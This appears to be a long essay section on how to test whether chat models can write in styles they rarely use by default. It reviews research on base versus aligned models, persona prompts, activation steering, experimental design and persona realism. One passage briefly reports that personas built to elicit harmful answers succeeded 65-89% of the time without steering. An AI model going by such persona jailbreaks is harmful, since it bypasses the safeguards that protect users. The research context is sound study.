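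### Getting a base model to imitate its aligned version

If alignment only selects from what the base model already does, a good enough prompt should get the base model to write like its aligned version. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested this on two pairs of models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, where each model had about 7 billion parameters. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from Zhou and colleagues' data.

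The base model first received only the question. Later prompts added instructions and three sample questions with answers, written at first by people and then by the aligned model. The most helpful prompt also included a two- or three-sentence summary of the aligned model's answer to the question being asked.

To compare two answers, they reduced each to its set of distinct word stems, leaving out common words like "the", and calculated the share of their combined stems that appeared in both. They took five answers from the base model and kept the one closest to the aligned model's answer. For comparison, they also measured how similar the aligned model's answers to the same question were to each other.

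| Llama 2 answers compared with those of its aligned version | Controversial questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, question only | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Base model, sample answers by people | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Base model, sample answers by the aligned model | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Base model, with a summary of the aligned answer | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Aligned model compared with itself | 0.36 | 0.34 |

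Lake and colleagues conclude that prompting can recover the aligned model's behaviour from the base model, and they present this as further evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

I don't think the last two rows justify quite so much.

The base model's figures are for the best of five answers, while the aligned model's are averages. When both are averaged, the base model with the summary scores 0.25 on the controversial questions, against the aligned model's 0.36, and 0.28 on the open-ended ones, against 0.34. The summary is a bigger problem, because it gives the base model much of the content it is supposed to produce itself. Without the summary, the best-of-five score never exceeds 0.29, whichever sample answers the prompt contains. The experiment therefore shows only that a base model can write an aligned answer when told roughly what to include.

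Shared vocabulary is also a poor measure of style, especially with the common words removed, because pronouns and other small words do much to make a text sound formal or chatty. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect and that larger models might behave differently. They left out tasks such as rewriting documents.

The experiment tests whether the assistant's style was already in the base model. A positive result doesn't imply that the base model's other styles are still in the assistant, which is what a persona test checks.

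### Sixteen models on Biber's dimensions

Linguists have better measures of style than shared vocabulary. In 1988 Douglas Biber counted 67 grammatical and lexical features, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, in texts from 23 registers (varieties of language tied to a situation, such as news reports or conversation). He looked for features that tend to occur together and found six dimensions along which texts vary.

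| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, as in conversation | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation ("over there") | Explicit reference |
| 4 | Open persuasion | Neutral exposition |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Tightly integrated |

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used these dimensions to compare 16 models with human writers. They started from 500 British texts of many genres, a collection they describe in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025). Each model had to continue a text from its first 500 words, and the human author's remaining 1,500 or so words served as the comparison. Base models got only the text. Instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained to follow instructions, were also told in a system prompt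 to continue "in the same manner and style", because otherwise they tended to summarise or analyse the passage.

People's style also varies within a text, so Milička and colleagues divided each model's average shift on a dimension by the standard error of the difference between the two human-written parts. The overall score is the square root of the sum of the six squared results, and lower is better. Standard errors shrink as the number of texts grows, so these scores are more useful for ranking models than for judging how large a shift would seem to a reader.

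The base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, came closest to human writing overall. Its average shift was about as large as the difference between the two parts of the human texts. OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 came especially close to human writing on the third dimension, where most models moved strongly towards explicit reference. Most models' texts were also more informational and less abstract than the human texts, but they generally matched them in how narrative they were.

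The two Llama models are the best comparison, since one is the tuned version of the other. The tuned version also matched many of the texts, but it failed completely on some, and those continuations all had very similar scores. The davinci-002 result is harder to attribute to the lack of post-training because, as Milička and colleagues note, davinci-002 was also the last of these models whose training data did not include text written by earlier language models.

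Their comparison of GPT-3.5-turbo with a "completion" version of the same model doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the completion version had also been through instruction tuning, as Milička and colleagues explain in their description of the collection. The chat model shifted mainly in fiction and left news and academic writing fairly stable. The completion version was erratic. It did very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at 0.

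The system prompt alone changed GPT-3.5-turbo's style substantially. With the long prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2023, the model wrote more like GPT-4 and its successors than like itself under the short prompt. Some of what users took to be the model's default style may therefore have come from a system prompt they couldn't see.

The advantage of base models did not carry over to Czech. Neither davinci-002 nor Llama 3.1 produced usable Czech text, and Claude 3 Opus, a post-trained model, had the best score, about 40. Hardly any model exceeded that score in English.

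Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, object that continuing a long passage mainly tests pretraining, because the prompt already contains the style. This favours base models, which learned to do little besides continue text. Their study instead described a situation, such as a forum for creative writing, and left the model to work out the appropriate style. All seven instruction-tuned models they tested differed measurably from human writers in all five registers, and larger models were not consistently closer. But they excluded base models, which tend not to follow instructions, so their results can't show whether post-training caused the difference.

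The objection doesn't explain why tuned models drifted from the right style even after Milička and colleagues gave them 500 words of it and explicitly asked them to keep to it. By the standards of the previous section, this is a prompted rate, but it comes from a single wording of the request. A model that drifted might have kept to the style better if asked to write as a novelist or a court reporter.

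## How persona and role prompts are used as a test

A novelist persona should help because of how chatbots produce conversation. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a developer can turn a base model into a chatbot without training it further. The developer writes the opening of a script, which introduces a helpful AI assistant and gives some sample dialogue, and then adds the user's message as the next line. The base model continues the script and is likely to write what a character of that description would say.

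On this account the assistant is one character among many. The others come from the novels, screenplays and interviews in the training data, and a persona prompt changes the description of the character the model is to play. Shanahan and colleagues add that a model's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all the characters it can produce. The persona test relies on this claim, because it implies that if any one character writes good unrhymed verse, the model can write it, even if the assistant writes it badly.

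A description can fit many characters, though. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of 20 questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. Unless the chatbot writes an object down, it never picks one and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object. Similarly, "You are a poet in Brooklyn" fits many poets, some of whom rhyme, so a single poem is weak evidence of what the prompt does.

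Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects their account. This gap matters because the makers of commercial chatbots train the assistant character into the weights, and a new description in the prompt might not override it.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character in the activations of three post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. At any one layer of the network they form a long list, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lu and colleagues located the default character in four steps:

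1. They used another language model to write five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and put the same 240 questions to every role.
2. A judge model labelled how fully each answer took on the role, and they discarded the answers that didn't.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers, which gave a point for each role (or two, if the model sometimes played the role only halfway).
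4. They did the same for the model's default behaviour, with no system prompt or a bland one such as "Respond as yourself".

They then calculated the directions along which the role points differed most. In all three models the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default point lay about 3% of the range from the consultant end, but well inside the range on the other directions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the default.

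To find out what the axis does, they added a multiple of it to the models' activations during writing, a technique called steering. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. When steered away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it was born in São Paulo. Extreme steering away from the assistant end made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. Steering toward the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers in character. Without steering, they gave such answers 65% to 89% of the time when prompted with personas designed to elicit them.

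Lu and colleagues also steered two base models along the axes they had found in the tuned versions. This shifted completions of "My job is to" towards supportive professions such as therapist and consultant. The assistant therefore seems to build on characters that the base model already had, as the role-play account predicts.

These results suggest that a persona prompt changes something relevant inside a post-trained model. In Gemma and Qwen, "poet" was among the five roles least similar to the default. Requests for a particular authorial voice also moved models away from the assistant end, although ordinary help with writing mostly did not. However, the judge scored whether an answer took on the role, not whether its style was right. The mystical prose shows that moving a model far enough from the assistant end can make its writing more literary whatever the persona, which could confound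 a test of style. None of the three models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning in these experiments.

Parts of the assistant remain active when a model takes on a persona. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) split the activations of a small Gemma model into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They compared the default assistant with four personas, including a janitor and a dog, and with characters in stories that the model wrote on request. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every persona. Most of the features tied to the assistant's traits and identity were almost never active in the stories. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) also found signs that models in character judge whether a text is their own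 by comparing it with what the assistant would have written.

"You are a janitor" and "Write a story about a janitor" are different tests. A model that keeps its assistant habits under the first prompt may drop them under the second, so it makes sense to try both before concluding that the model can't write in a particular style.

### Building the test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot that rhymes by default can write unrhymed verse. She asks for poems on many subjects, such as "a poem about a ferry crossing", and changes only what comes before the request.

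| Prompt | Text before the request |
|---|---|
| Neutral | None |
| Persona | "You are a poet in Brooklyn in 1855, setting the type for your first book." |
| Irrelevant persona | "You are a dentist in Ohio. Your favourite colour is green." |
| Direct instruction | "Do not use rhyme." |
| Examples | Three unrhymed poems on other subjects |

She should choose the style marker, such as Heuser's threshold of 40% rhymed lines, before generating anything. If she instead tries 20 unrelated markers afterwards, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to change with the persona.

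The persona prompt shouldn't name the marker either. Describing a Brooklyn poet as someone "who despises rhyme" amounts to telling the model not to rhyme. If the poems don't rhyme, nobody can tell whether the persona or the word "rhyme" was responsible. The version in the table leaves the model to infer the style from the place, the date and the printing.

The neutral prompt gives the default rate, which is the baseline needed to measure the persona's effect. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve models' performance and criticised several for having no such baseline.

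A prompt can also give away the style without the researcher noticing. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had Qwen 3 32B write posts on the same topics as real posts by 50 bloggers. When the prompt quoted the first sentence of the real post, a judge model decided in half of cases that the blogger could have written the result, even though Qwen had no other information about the blogger. When the prompt was a neutral summary of the post, the figure fell to 22%. The leak also reversed the apparent effect of adding five of the blogger's posts to the prompt, which seemed to improve the imitation with the summaries but worsen it with the quoted sentences.

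She needs several persona prompts because the wording matters. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the team that wrote *LIMA*) compared prompts that differed in one attribute of the persona, such as risk tolerance, and measured how the model's choice between two answers shifted. They then reworded the prompts. In all six pairs of models tested this way, patterns learned from the original prompts predicted the new answers less well than patterns learned from the reworded ones. The models were choosing between answers rather than writing, but there is no obvious reason why style would be less sensitive to wording.

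Any rewording of a prompt will probably change the output somewhat, even if it doesn't introduce a persona. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) measured this variation with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" and compared it with the variation across 162 personas. Results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases in all seven models and on all five datasets. Adding the same check to a test of style would take little extra work.

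The irrelevant persona tests whether any character at all would have produced the style. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and their colleagues gave nine models personas consisting only of a name or a favourite colour, neither of which should affect the answer to a mathematics problem. In the worst cases, accuracy dropped by almost 30 percentage points. If the Ohio dentist drops rhyme as often as the Brooklyn poet, the poet's background doesn't explain the change, and the move away from the assistant is a more likely cause. The reverse mistake is also possible, because no persona is certain to be irrelevant to style. Using several irrelevant personas, about as long and vivid as the real ones, is safer.

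Each prompt then needs many samples, each from a new conversation so that earlier poems can't influence later ones. The poems should also cover many subjects, because 300 poems about ten subjects contain less information than 300 poems about 300 subjects. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that results on related questions aren't independent, and that the usual formulas for error margins can mislead if they ignore this.

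Whoever scores the poems should not know which prompt produced them. A scorer who expects the Brooklyn poet to avoid rhyme may overlook a few rhymes. The researcher can shuffle the poems and cut any line in which the character introduces himself, but the scorer may still recognise a strong persona from the rest of the poem.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. In one of Sawant's methods, a language model described a blogger's style from old posts, and Qwen wrote new posts from that description. The judge, another language model, drew up its own list of the blogger's traits in much the same way and checked the new posts against it. Posts written from the descriptions showed 54% of the listed traits, compared with 43% for genuine posts by the same bloggers. An imitation can't be more like a blogger's writing than the real thing, so the scores evidently reflected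 something other than resemblance. Sawant suggests that they reflected how well the model followed the description. Countable markers are a useful check on a judge's scores. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how personas drift in long programming sessions, compared a judge's scores with six features calculated without a judge, and the two agreed.

Results are measured against human writing. By Heuser's count, postwar poets still rhymed 4% of the time, so a model doesn't need to rhyme less often than that to match them. The human and generated texts should cover the same content, because otherwise a difference in subject can look like a difference in style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) does this by giving the model a summary of a particular human text to write up.

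Sawant's comparison shows how much the human figures matter. He used a program trained to recognise authors, which scores how similar two sets of posts are.

| Posts compared with a blogger's own | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Qwen, no information about the blogger | 0.484 |
| Qwen, description of the blogger's style | 0.502 |
| Qwen, five sample posts | 0.508 |
| A different blogger | 0.626 |
| The same blogger | 0.756 |

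The last two rows show that Qwen's imitations resembled the blogger less than a random stranger's posts did. Without that comparison, the rise from 0.484 to 0.508 might look like progress. Sawant concludes that a model's authorial fingerprint is built in and that context can't remove it. This goes too far, because he tried only three ways of supplying the style, and an untried prompt might do better.

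### Speaker, instruction and examples

A direct instruction names one property and leaves the rest of the output to the model's defaults. "Do not use rhyme" may remove the rhymes but keep the four-line stanzas. A direct instruction also depends on the model having learned the term it uses, which was apparently the problem with "blank verse" in Heuser's study.

A persona prompt names a speaker, and the model infers the properties of that speaker's writing. These can include properties the researcher didn't think of, such as long lines or lists of street trades. The prompt helps only if the training data connected that sort of speaker with that sort of writing. It may also change the content and accuracy of the output as well as its style.

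Pasted examples show the style without naming it, so they can work even for a style that has no name. But the model has to infer which features matter. Given three unrhymed poems about harbours, it might write a rhymed poem about a harbour. It may also copy phrases from the examples.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) found evidence that instructions and examples also work differently inside a model. They gave Llama models simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, using either an instruction or examples. For each kind of prompt, they identified the 20 attention heads (the components that carry information from one token to another) that contributed most to the right answers. The two lists shared only four heads in the models with 8 billion parameters and seven in those with 3 billion.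 Artificially adding the signals from both kinds of prompt usually raised accuracy more than adding either one alone, although part of this gain came from the added signal being stronger. Davidson and colleagues didn't test personas or style, so their results only make it plausible that the three kinds of prompt differ in the same way for poems.

So failure under a persona, an instruction and a set of examples is much better evidence of inability than failure under three personas. Mixed results are informative too. If "Do not use rhyme" works as well as the Brooklyn poet persona, the model was merely disinclined, and the persona served only as a request. If the persona works but the instruction fails, the model has the ability and something is wrong with the instruction. If only the examples work, the model may have misinterpreted the other prompts, but the researcher should check whether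 the poems copy the examples before drawing that conclusion.

### How little a zero proves

A test of a rare style often produces no instances of it. If the style's true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent outputs contain none is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. If none of $n$ patients has it, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence.

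For 300 outputs the limit is 1%, because a style with a true rate of 1% would be absent from all 300 about one time in 20. The plain style from the worked example on reward training, with a rate of 0.3%, would be absent about 41% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 outputs.

Standard software can hide this uncertainty. The bootstrap, a common way to calculate an error margin, draws new samples at random from the results already collected. If those results are all zeros, every new sample is too, and the range runs from zero to zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns about this and recommends methods that still report some uncertainty.

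The rule also works in the other direction. A persona prompt that produces unrhymed verse in 20 out of 20 poems might still fail about 14% of the time.

The rule also assumes that the researcher would have recognised the style if it had appeared. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part, when a study reports no adverse effects.

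### No miracles in 300 outputs

Shigemura's main evidence that language models suppress something they have learned is that none of the 300 outputs he collected in February 2026 contained a supernatural or coincidental solution. He reports an upper limit of 1.2% for the true rate, using a slightly more cautious calculation than the rule of three.

The relevant sample is smaller than 300. Shigemura wrote ten scenarios, turned each into a request for a story and a request for practical advice, and ran the 20 prompts five times on each chatbot. Nobody should expect a chatbot to recommend divine intervention to someone about to miss a deadline, so the 150 pieces of advice reveal little about suppression. The 150 stories give a limit of 2%, or 6% for each chatbot separately. These limits assume the stories were independent. At the extreme, if every chatbot wrote much the same story all five times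 for each scenario, the 150 stories would amount to only 30, and the limit would be about 10%.

The scenarios may also have discouraged miracles. Shigemura calls them neutral, but his descriptions include "skill gap requiring learning or adaptation" and "time pressure requiring prioritization", which specify a solution as well as a problem. If the prompts conveyed these solutions, a story in which an angel supplies the missing skill would not have fit the request.

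His scoring also made a zero more likely. He was the only reader, and in doubtful cases he didn't count a solution as a miracle if it could be read as having a mechanism within the story's logic. A spell that follows the rules of its fictional world might well count as an ordinary cause by that standard.

It's also unclear what rate he should have expected. He had no stories by people writing to the same prompts, and modern short stories seldom end in a miracle. If 1% of human writers' stories ended in one, a sample of this size couldn't show that the chatbots differed from them. He also used the chatbots through their websites, where a company's hidden system prompt may have affected what they wrote by default.

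Shigemura also made separate requests for examples of such solutions, and 80% to 87% of them succeeded, but these results can't fill the gaps. A chatbot can answer by recalling the gods who descend at the end of Greek tragedies, so the figures don't show how often prompting produces the behaviour whose default rate was zero. Adding the requests without registering a plan in advance also left more room to choose wordings or counting rules that happen to work. Shigemura acknowledges the lack of a plan and presents the figures as a rough check that the chatbots knew of such solutions.

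The chatbots could very probably have written such stories, but testing the suggestion that alignment training caused the absence would require comparing the chatbots with base models.

A better version would keep the ten story prompts and change what comes before them. One persona could be a monk compiling the lives of saints, and an irrelevant one could be the Ohio dentist. The direct instruction would be "A miracle solves the problem." Shigemura mentions a milder wording that he didn't try, "you may include supernatural elements", which only gives permission. If permission alone brought the miracles back, the chatbots had probably been treating them as unwelcome. If miracles appeared only under the instruction or in the monk's stories, the chatbots could write them but needed a definite reason to.

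## What a successful persona prompt shows

If nine out of ten of the monk's stories contain miracles, the zero in Shigemura's results was due to disinclination rather than inability. One successful prompt is enough to show this, even if many others failed.

The conclusion holds only for the style the researcher tested, at the standard she applied. If the Brooklyn poet persona reliably avoids rhyme, the model can write unrhymed verse, but the verse may still be poor, or nothing like Whitman's. The success also doesn't explain why the default rate was low. Post-training may have made the style rare, as it seems to have done with unrhymed verse in Llama 3.1, or the style may have been just as rare in the base model. Likewise, playing a convincing villain shows little more than that the model can write villains.

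### Passing for human

The clearest comparison of the same models with and without a persona comes from a Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to pick out the person. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, the interrogator chatted with both at the same time for five minutes before choosing. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

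GPT-4.5 and the largest Llama 3.1 model each played with two prompts. The short prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and doesn't know much about the world. It specified that he uses some slang, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time, never ends a sentence with a full stop and leaves the apostrophes out of contractions.

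| AI player | Chosen as the human by undergraduates | By Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |

GPT-4.5 reached 73% with the persona prompt, so its 36% with the short prompt wasn't the limit of its ability. Jones and Bergen had picked the persona prompt as the best of five in an earlier study, but they counted only new games, so that choice didn't inflate the 73%.

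The 36% came from a short prompt that already asked the model to pass as human, so the experiment compares a brief instruction with a detailed one and doesn't measure a default rate. The persona prompt also specifies style markers, including punctuation. To learn whether the character or the punctuation rules raised the rate, Jones and Bergen would have had to test each without the other.

Interrogators most often justified their choice by the witness's linguistic style, which raises the possibility that the models won through superficial tricks, such as using grammar that people don't associate with AI. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks can't fully explain the result, because the model has to seem more human than the real person it is competing against. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a perfect imitation of the human players would win only half its games. Interrogators chose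 GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so they were noticing a real difference between it and the humans and mistaking that difference for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. Either a caricature of a laid-back teenager or a faithful imitation of the sort of person who is easiest to recognise as human could produce that result. Llama's 56% is closer to what a faithful imitation of the actual participants would score, though it averages two quite different groups.

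### What else the prompt changes

Counting rhymes does not show what else a prompt changed in a model's answer. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for such side effects in one-word style requests. They collected 12 common style words, such as "friendly", "expert" and "concise", from prompts in papers about conversational agents. Three models answered the opening messages of 200 conversations, with and without a style request such as "Please be concise in your response". A judge model compared each styled answer with a neutral one on all 12 qualities, so a score of 50% means that the request had no effect on that quality.

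The concise answers won only 25.6% of the comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Asking for efficiency also shortened the answers but lowered the win rates less, to 37.8% and 33.8%. These figures measure how expert an answer seems, not whether it is right, and a judge biased toward long answers would tend to produce the same pattern.

A side effect can be either a default or a real limit, and asking for both qualities at once tests which it is. Cho and colleagues did this for five pairs of qualities.

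| Model and request | First quality, win rate | Second quality, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, "concise" | Concise: 81% | Expert: 28% |
| Llama 3, "expert" | Concise: 48% | Expert: 71% |
| Llama 3, "concise and expert" | Concise: 48% | Expert: 71% |
| Qwen 3, "polite" | Polite: 70% | Efficient: 44% |
| Qwen 3, "polite and efficient" | Polite: 98% | Efficient: 64% |

Qwen could evidently be polite and efficient together, but asking for politeness made it less efficient unless the prompt asked otherwise. With Llama, adding "concise" to a request for expertise made no difference. Expertise and conciseness might really conflict in this small model, or a more careful wording might get both.

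Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured side effects with formulas instead of a judge. They had models rewrite news articles, social media posts and other texts to order, for instance to make a text much harder to read and slightly longer. Every text received a score from 0 to 1 for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, which makes it a point in a four-dimensional space. If $z_0$ is the original text, $z^*$ the requested point and $\hat{z}$ the point where the rewrite lands, the steering error is the distance $\|\hat{z} - z^*\|$. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

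- Miscalibration is the part of the error that lies along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change, $\|z^* - z_0\|$.
- Orthogonality, their measure of side effects, is the part at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the size of the actual change, $\|\hat{z} - z_0\|$.

For example, a user asks a model to make a text 0.4 harder to read and change nothing else. The model makes it 0.3 harder to read and also 0.4 more formal. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.4^2}$, or about 0.41. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and orthogonality is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Someone who measured only reading difficulty would find that the model made three quarters of the requested change, and would miss the change in formality.

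Real models behaved rather like this one. The median orthogonality of Llama 3.3 70B was 0.718, the best in its family. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects were hardly smaller. When asked only for harder text, Llama also wrote more formal text. This doesn't follow from the formulas, since difficulty is calculated from sentence and word length, and formality from parts of speech. Requests that went against the usual pairing, such as harder but less formal, had a larger median error (0.535) than requests that went with it (0.404).

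More detailed prompts did not eliminate the side effects, but repeated sampling helped. The best of four rewrites by the small Llama 3.1 8B had a lower median error than a single rewrite by any model tested. Chang and colleagues conclude that the model can produce better rewrites but rarely does. This is close to disinclination, except that nobody found a prompt that reliably produced them.

Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model with reinforcement learning on only two attributes, difficulty and formality, with the steering error as a penalty. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but orthogonality did not fall (0.147 before, 0.160 after). They count it as progress that the tuned model had similar side effects whether requests followed the usual pairing or went against it. But their averages suggest that this happened because side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on requests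 that followed the pairing, while they barely changed on the others, from 0.330 to 0.317.

These requests all named a quality directly. A persona implies many qualities at once, so it probably has at least as many side effects, some of them wanted. Longer lines, for example, would be a welcome side effect of asking for the Brooklyn poet. But if the writing also became more formal, a researcher who had counted only rhymes couldn't tell whether the prompt had produced the poet's style or just a more formal register.

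The details in a persona prompt can also make little difference. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, gave models 100 creative-writing requests with 100 detailed personas, and again with only the first few words of each description. For example, they shortened "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" to "a PR manager". With large models, including a persona made the wording of the answers somewhat more varied, but the extra detail had no noticeable further effect. If a long persona prompt succeeds, a researcher should therefore test a shorter version before attributing the success to any particular detail, since "You are a poet" may work as well as a prompt that also mentions Brooklyn, 1855 and the printing press.

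### Many personas, few differences

Each persona in a large set can look plausible on its own even though the set as a whole is far less varied than real people. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call this persona collapse. They invented 1,144 people with 26 attributes each, including age, country, politics and hobbies, and had eight post-trained models play them. Each persona filled in a personality questionnaire, rating 44 statements from 1 to 5. Xiao and colleagues compared these ratings with those of 2,058 real people in the United States.

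They used three measures of the shape of the crowd.

*Coverage* measures how much of the human range the personas reach. Each real person's point is the centre of a sphere just large enough to reach that person's $k$-th nearest human neighbour, where $k$ is fixed. Coverage is the fraction of these spheres that contain at least one persona.

*Uniformity* concerns clumping. Pick random locations in the region that the personas occupy, measure the distance from each to the nearest persona, and call the total $U$. Then pick the same number of personas, measure the distance from each to its nearest fellow persona, and call that total $W$. The score is

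$H = \dfrac{U}{U + W}$

If the personas are scattered at random, the two totals are about equal and $H$ is near 0.5. If they sit in tight clumps, $W$ is small and $H$ approaches 1. If they are evenly spaced, like points on a grid, $H$ moves towards 0.

*Complexity* estimates how many independent ways the personas differ from their near neighbours. For points spread along a line, doubling the distance from one of them doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. On a flat surface the number quadruples, and in $d$ dimensions it is multiplied by $2^d$. Complexity is the value of $d$ estimated from the spacing of the neighbours.

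| Population | Coverage | Uniformity ($H$) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

The table shows why one measure isn't enough. Qwen3-4B's personas cover most of the human range, but they differ in about half as many ways as people do. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, has the most varied personas, but hardly any of them are near a real person. CoSER-Llama-8B, also trained for role-play, gave the middle answer, 3, to 84% of the questions. Going from 50 personas to 1,100 did little to close the gap for any model.

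Xiao and colleagues also found that models exaggerated the differences between personas. They assigned each persona a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait. In the models that followed these assignments most closely, "high" and "low" personas differed by more than 6 standard deviations (a measure of how much members of the same group vary), and in Qwen3-32B they differed by 13.7. They compare this with human groups, which usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations.

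That comparison makes the models look too extreme, because the human figures are for groups such as men and women, which weren't selected for high or low scores. If trait scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of scorers differ by about 4 on the same scale. Gaps of 6 to 14 still look like caricature, but much less extreme caricature than the figure of 0.5 suggests.

The results also depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B had the most clustered personality answers, but its answers to 131 moral questions were the most complex of any model's. When the personas introduced themselves in free text, 89% mentioned their gender and 86% their country, but only 30% mentioned their age and 23% their social class. Xiao and colleagues treat these omissions as a loss of information, but they had no introductions by real people for comparison, and real people may not often mention their social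 class either.

Further training on role-play reduced coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 in the Llama model that became CoSER-Llama-8B. The study can't show whether post-training caused the collapse in the first place, because all eight models were already post-trained. It also included none of the leading commercial models.

In a test of style, collapse matters if the claim is about range. A thousand unrhymed poems by a thousand invented poets show that a model can avoid rhyme, but not that it can write in even ten styles.

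### Playing someone less able

Most persona tests require a model to do something it rarely does by default. For example, a model playing someone who knows less than it does has to make the mistakes that person would make.

Researchers noticed early that this was difficult. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had models play the participants in four well-known kinds of experiment. Recent models reproduced the human findings in three of them. The fourth tested the wisdom of crowds, in which people estimate quantities and their errors tend to cancel out. Some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave answers that were too accurate for the people they were playing, which the paper calls a "hyper-accuracy distortion".

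Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, were more optimistic. They had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. In one task, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent asks where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds often say the drawer because they don't take into account that Maxi didn't see the move. Most children answer correctly from about age four.

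The simulated children used more complex language and, overall, gave more right answers as they got older. But GPT-4 answered the Maxi question correctly most of the time even when simulating a one-year-old. One simulated one-year-old replied "Cup-cup! Choco!", which Milička and colleagues give as an example of realistic baby talk. It also appears to be the right answer, so the model had copied a small child's speech but not the reasoning.

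Another prompt had the model explain the psychology of child development before playing the child. One simulated two-year-old still gave the correct answer, "Cupboard!", even though the model added a note in brackets explaining that children of that age don't yet understand that other people can have different beliefs. Milička and colleagues suspected that RLHF might cause this excess accuracy, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5-turbo in size as well as tuning, and no base version of GPT-4 was available to test.

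Newer models still have this problem. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on a reading test of 750 questions. They prompted the models to give the answers of a typical pupil aged 10 or 11 who "may not always answer correctly". The pupils in the main comparison group got 68.7% right, while the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. The strongest models tended to be the least realistic.

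The prompt's wording may explain part of this. If seven in ten pupils answer each question correctly, the typical answer is always the correct one, and a model that gives it every time will score 100%. That simulates a class very poorly, but it is a defensible reading of the word "typical". A prompt describing a particular pupil, such as one who struggles with long words, would be a fairer test of whether the models can play a weak reader.

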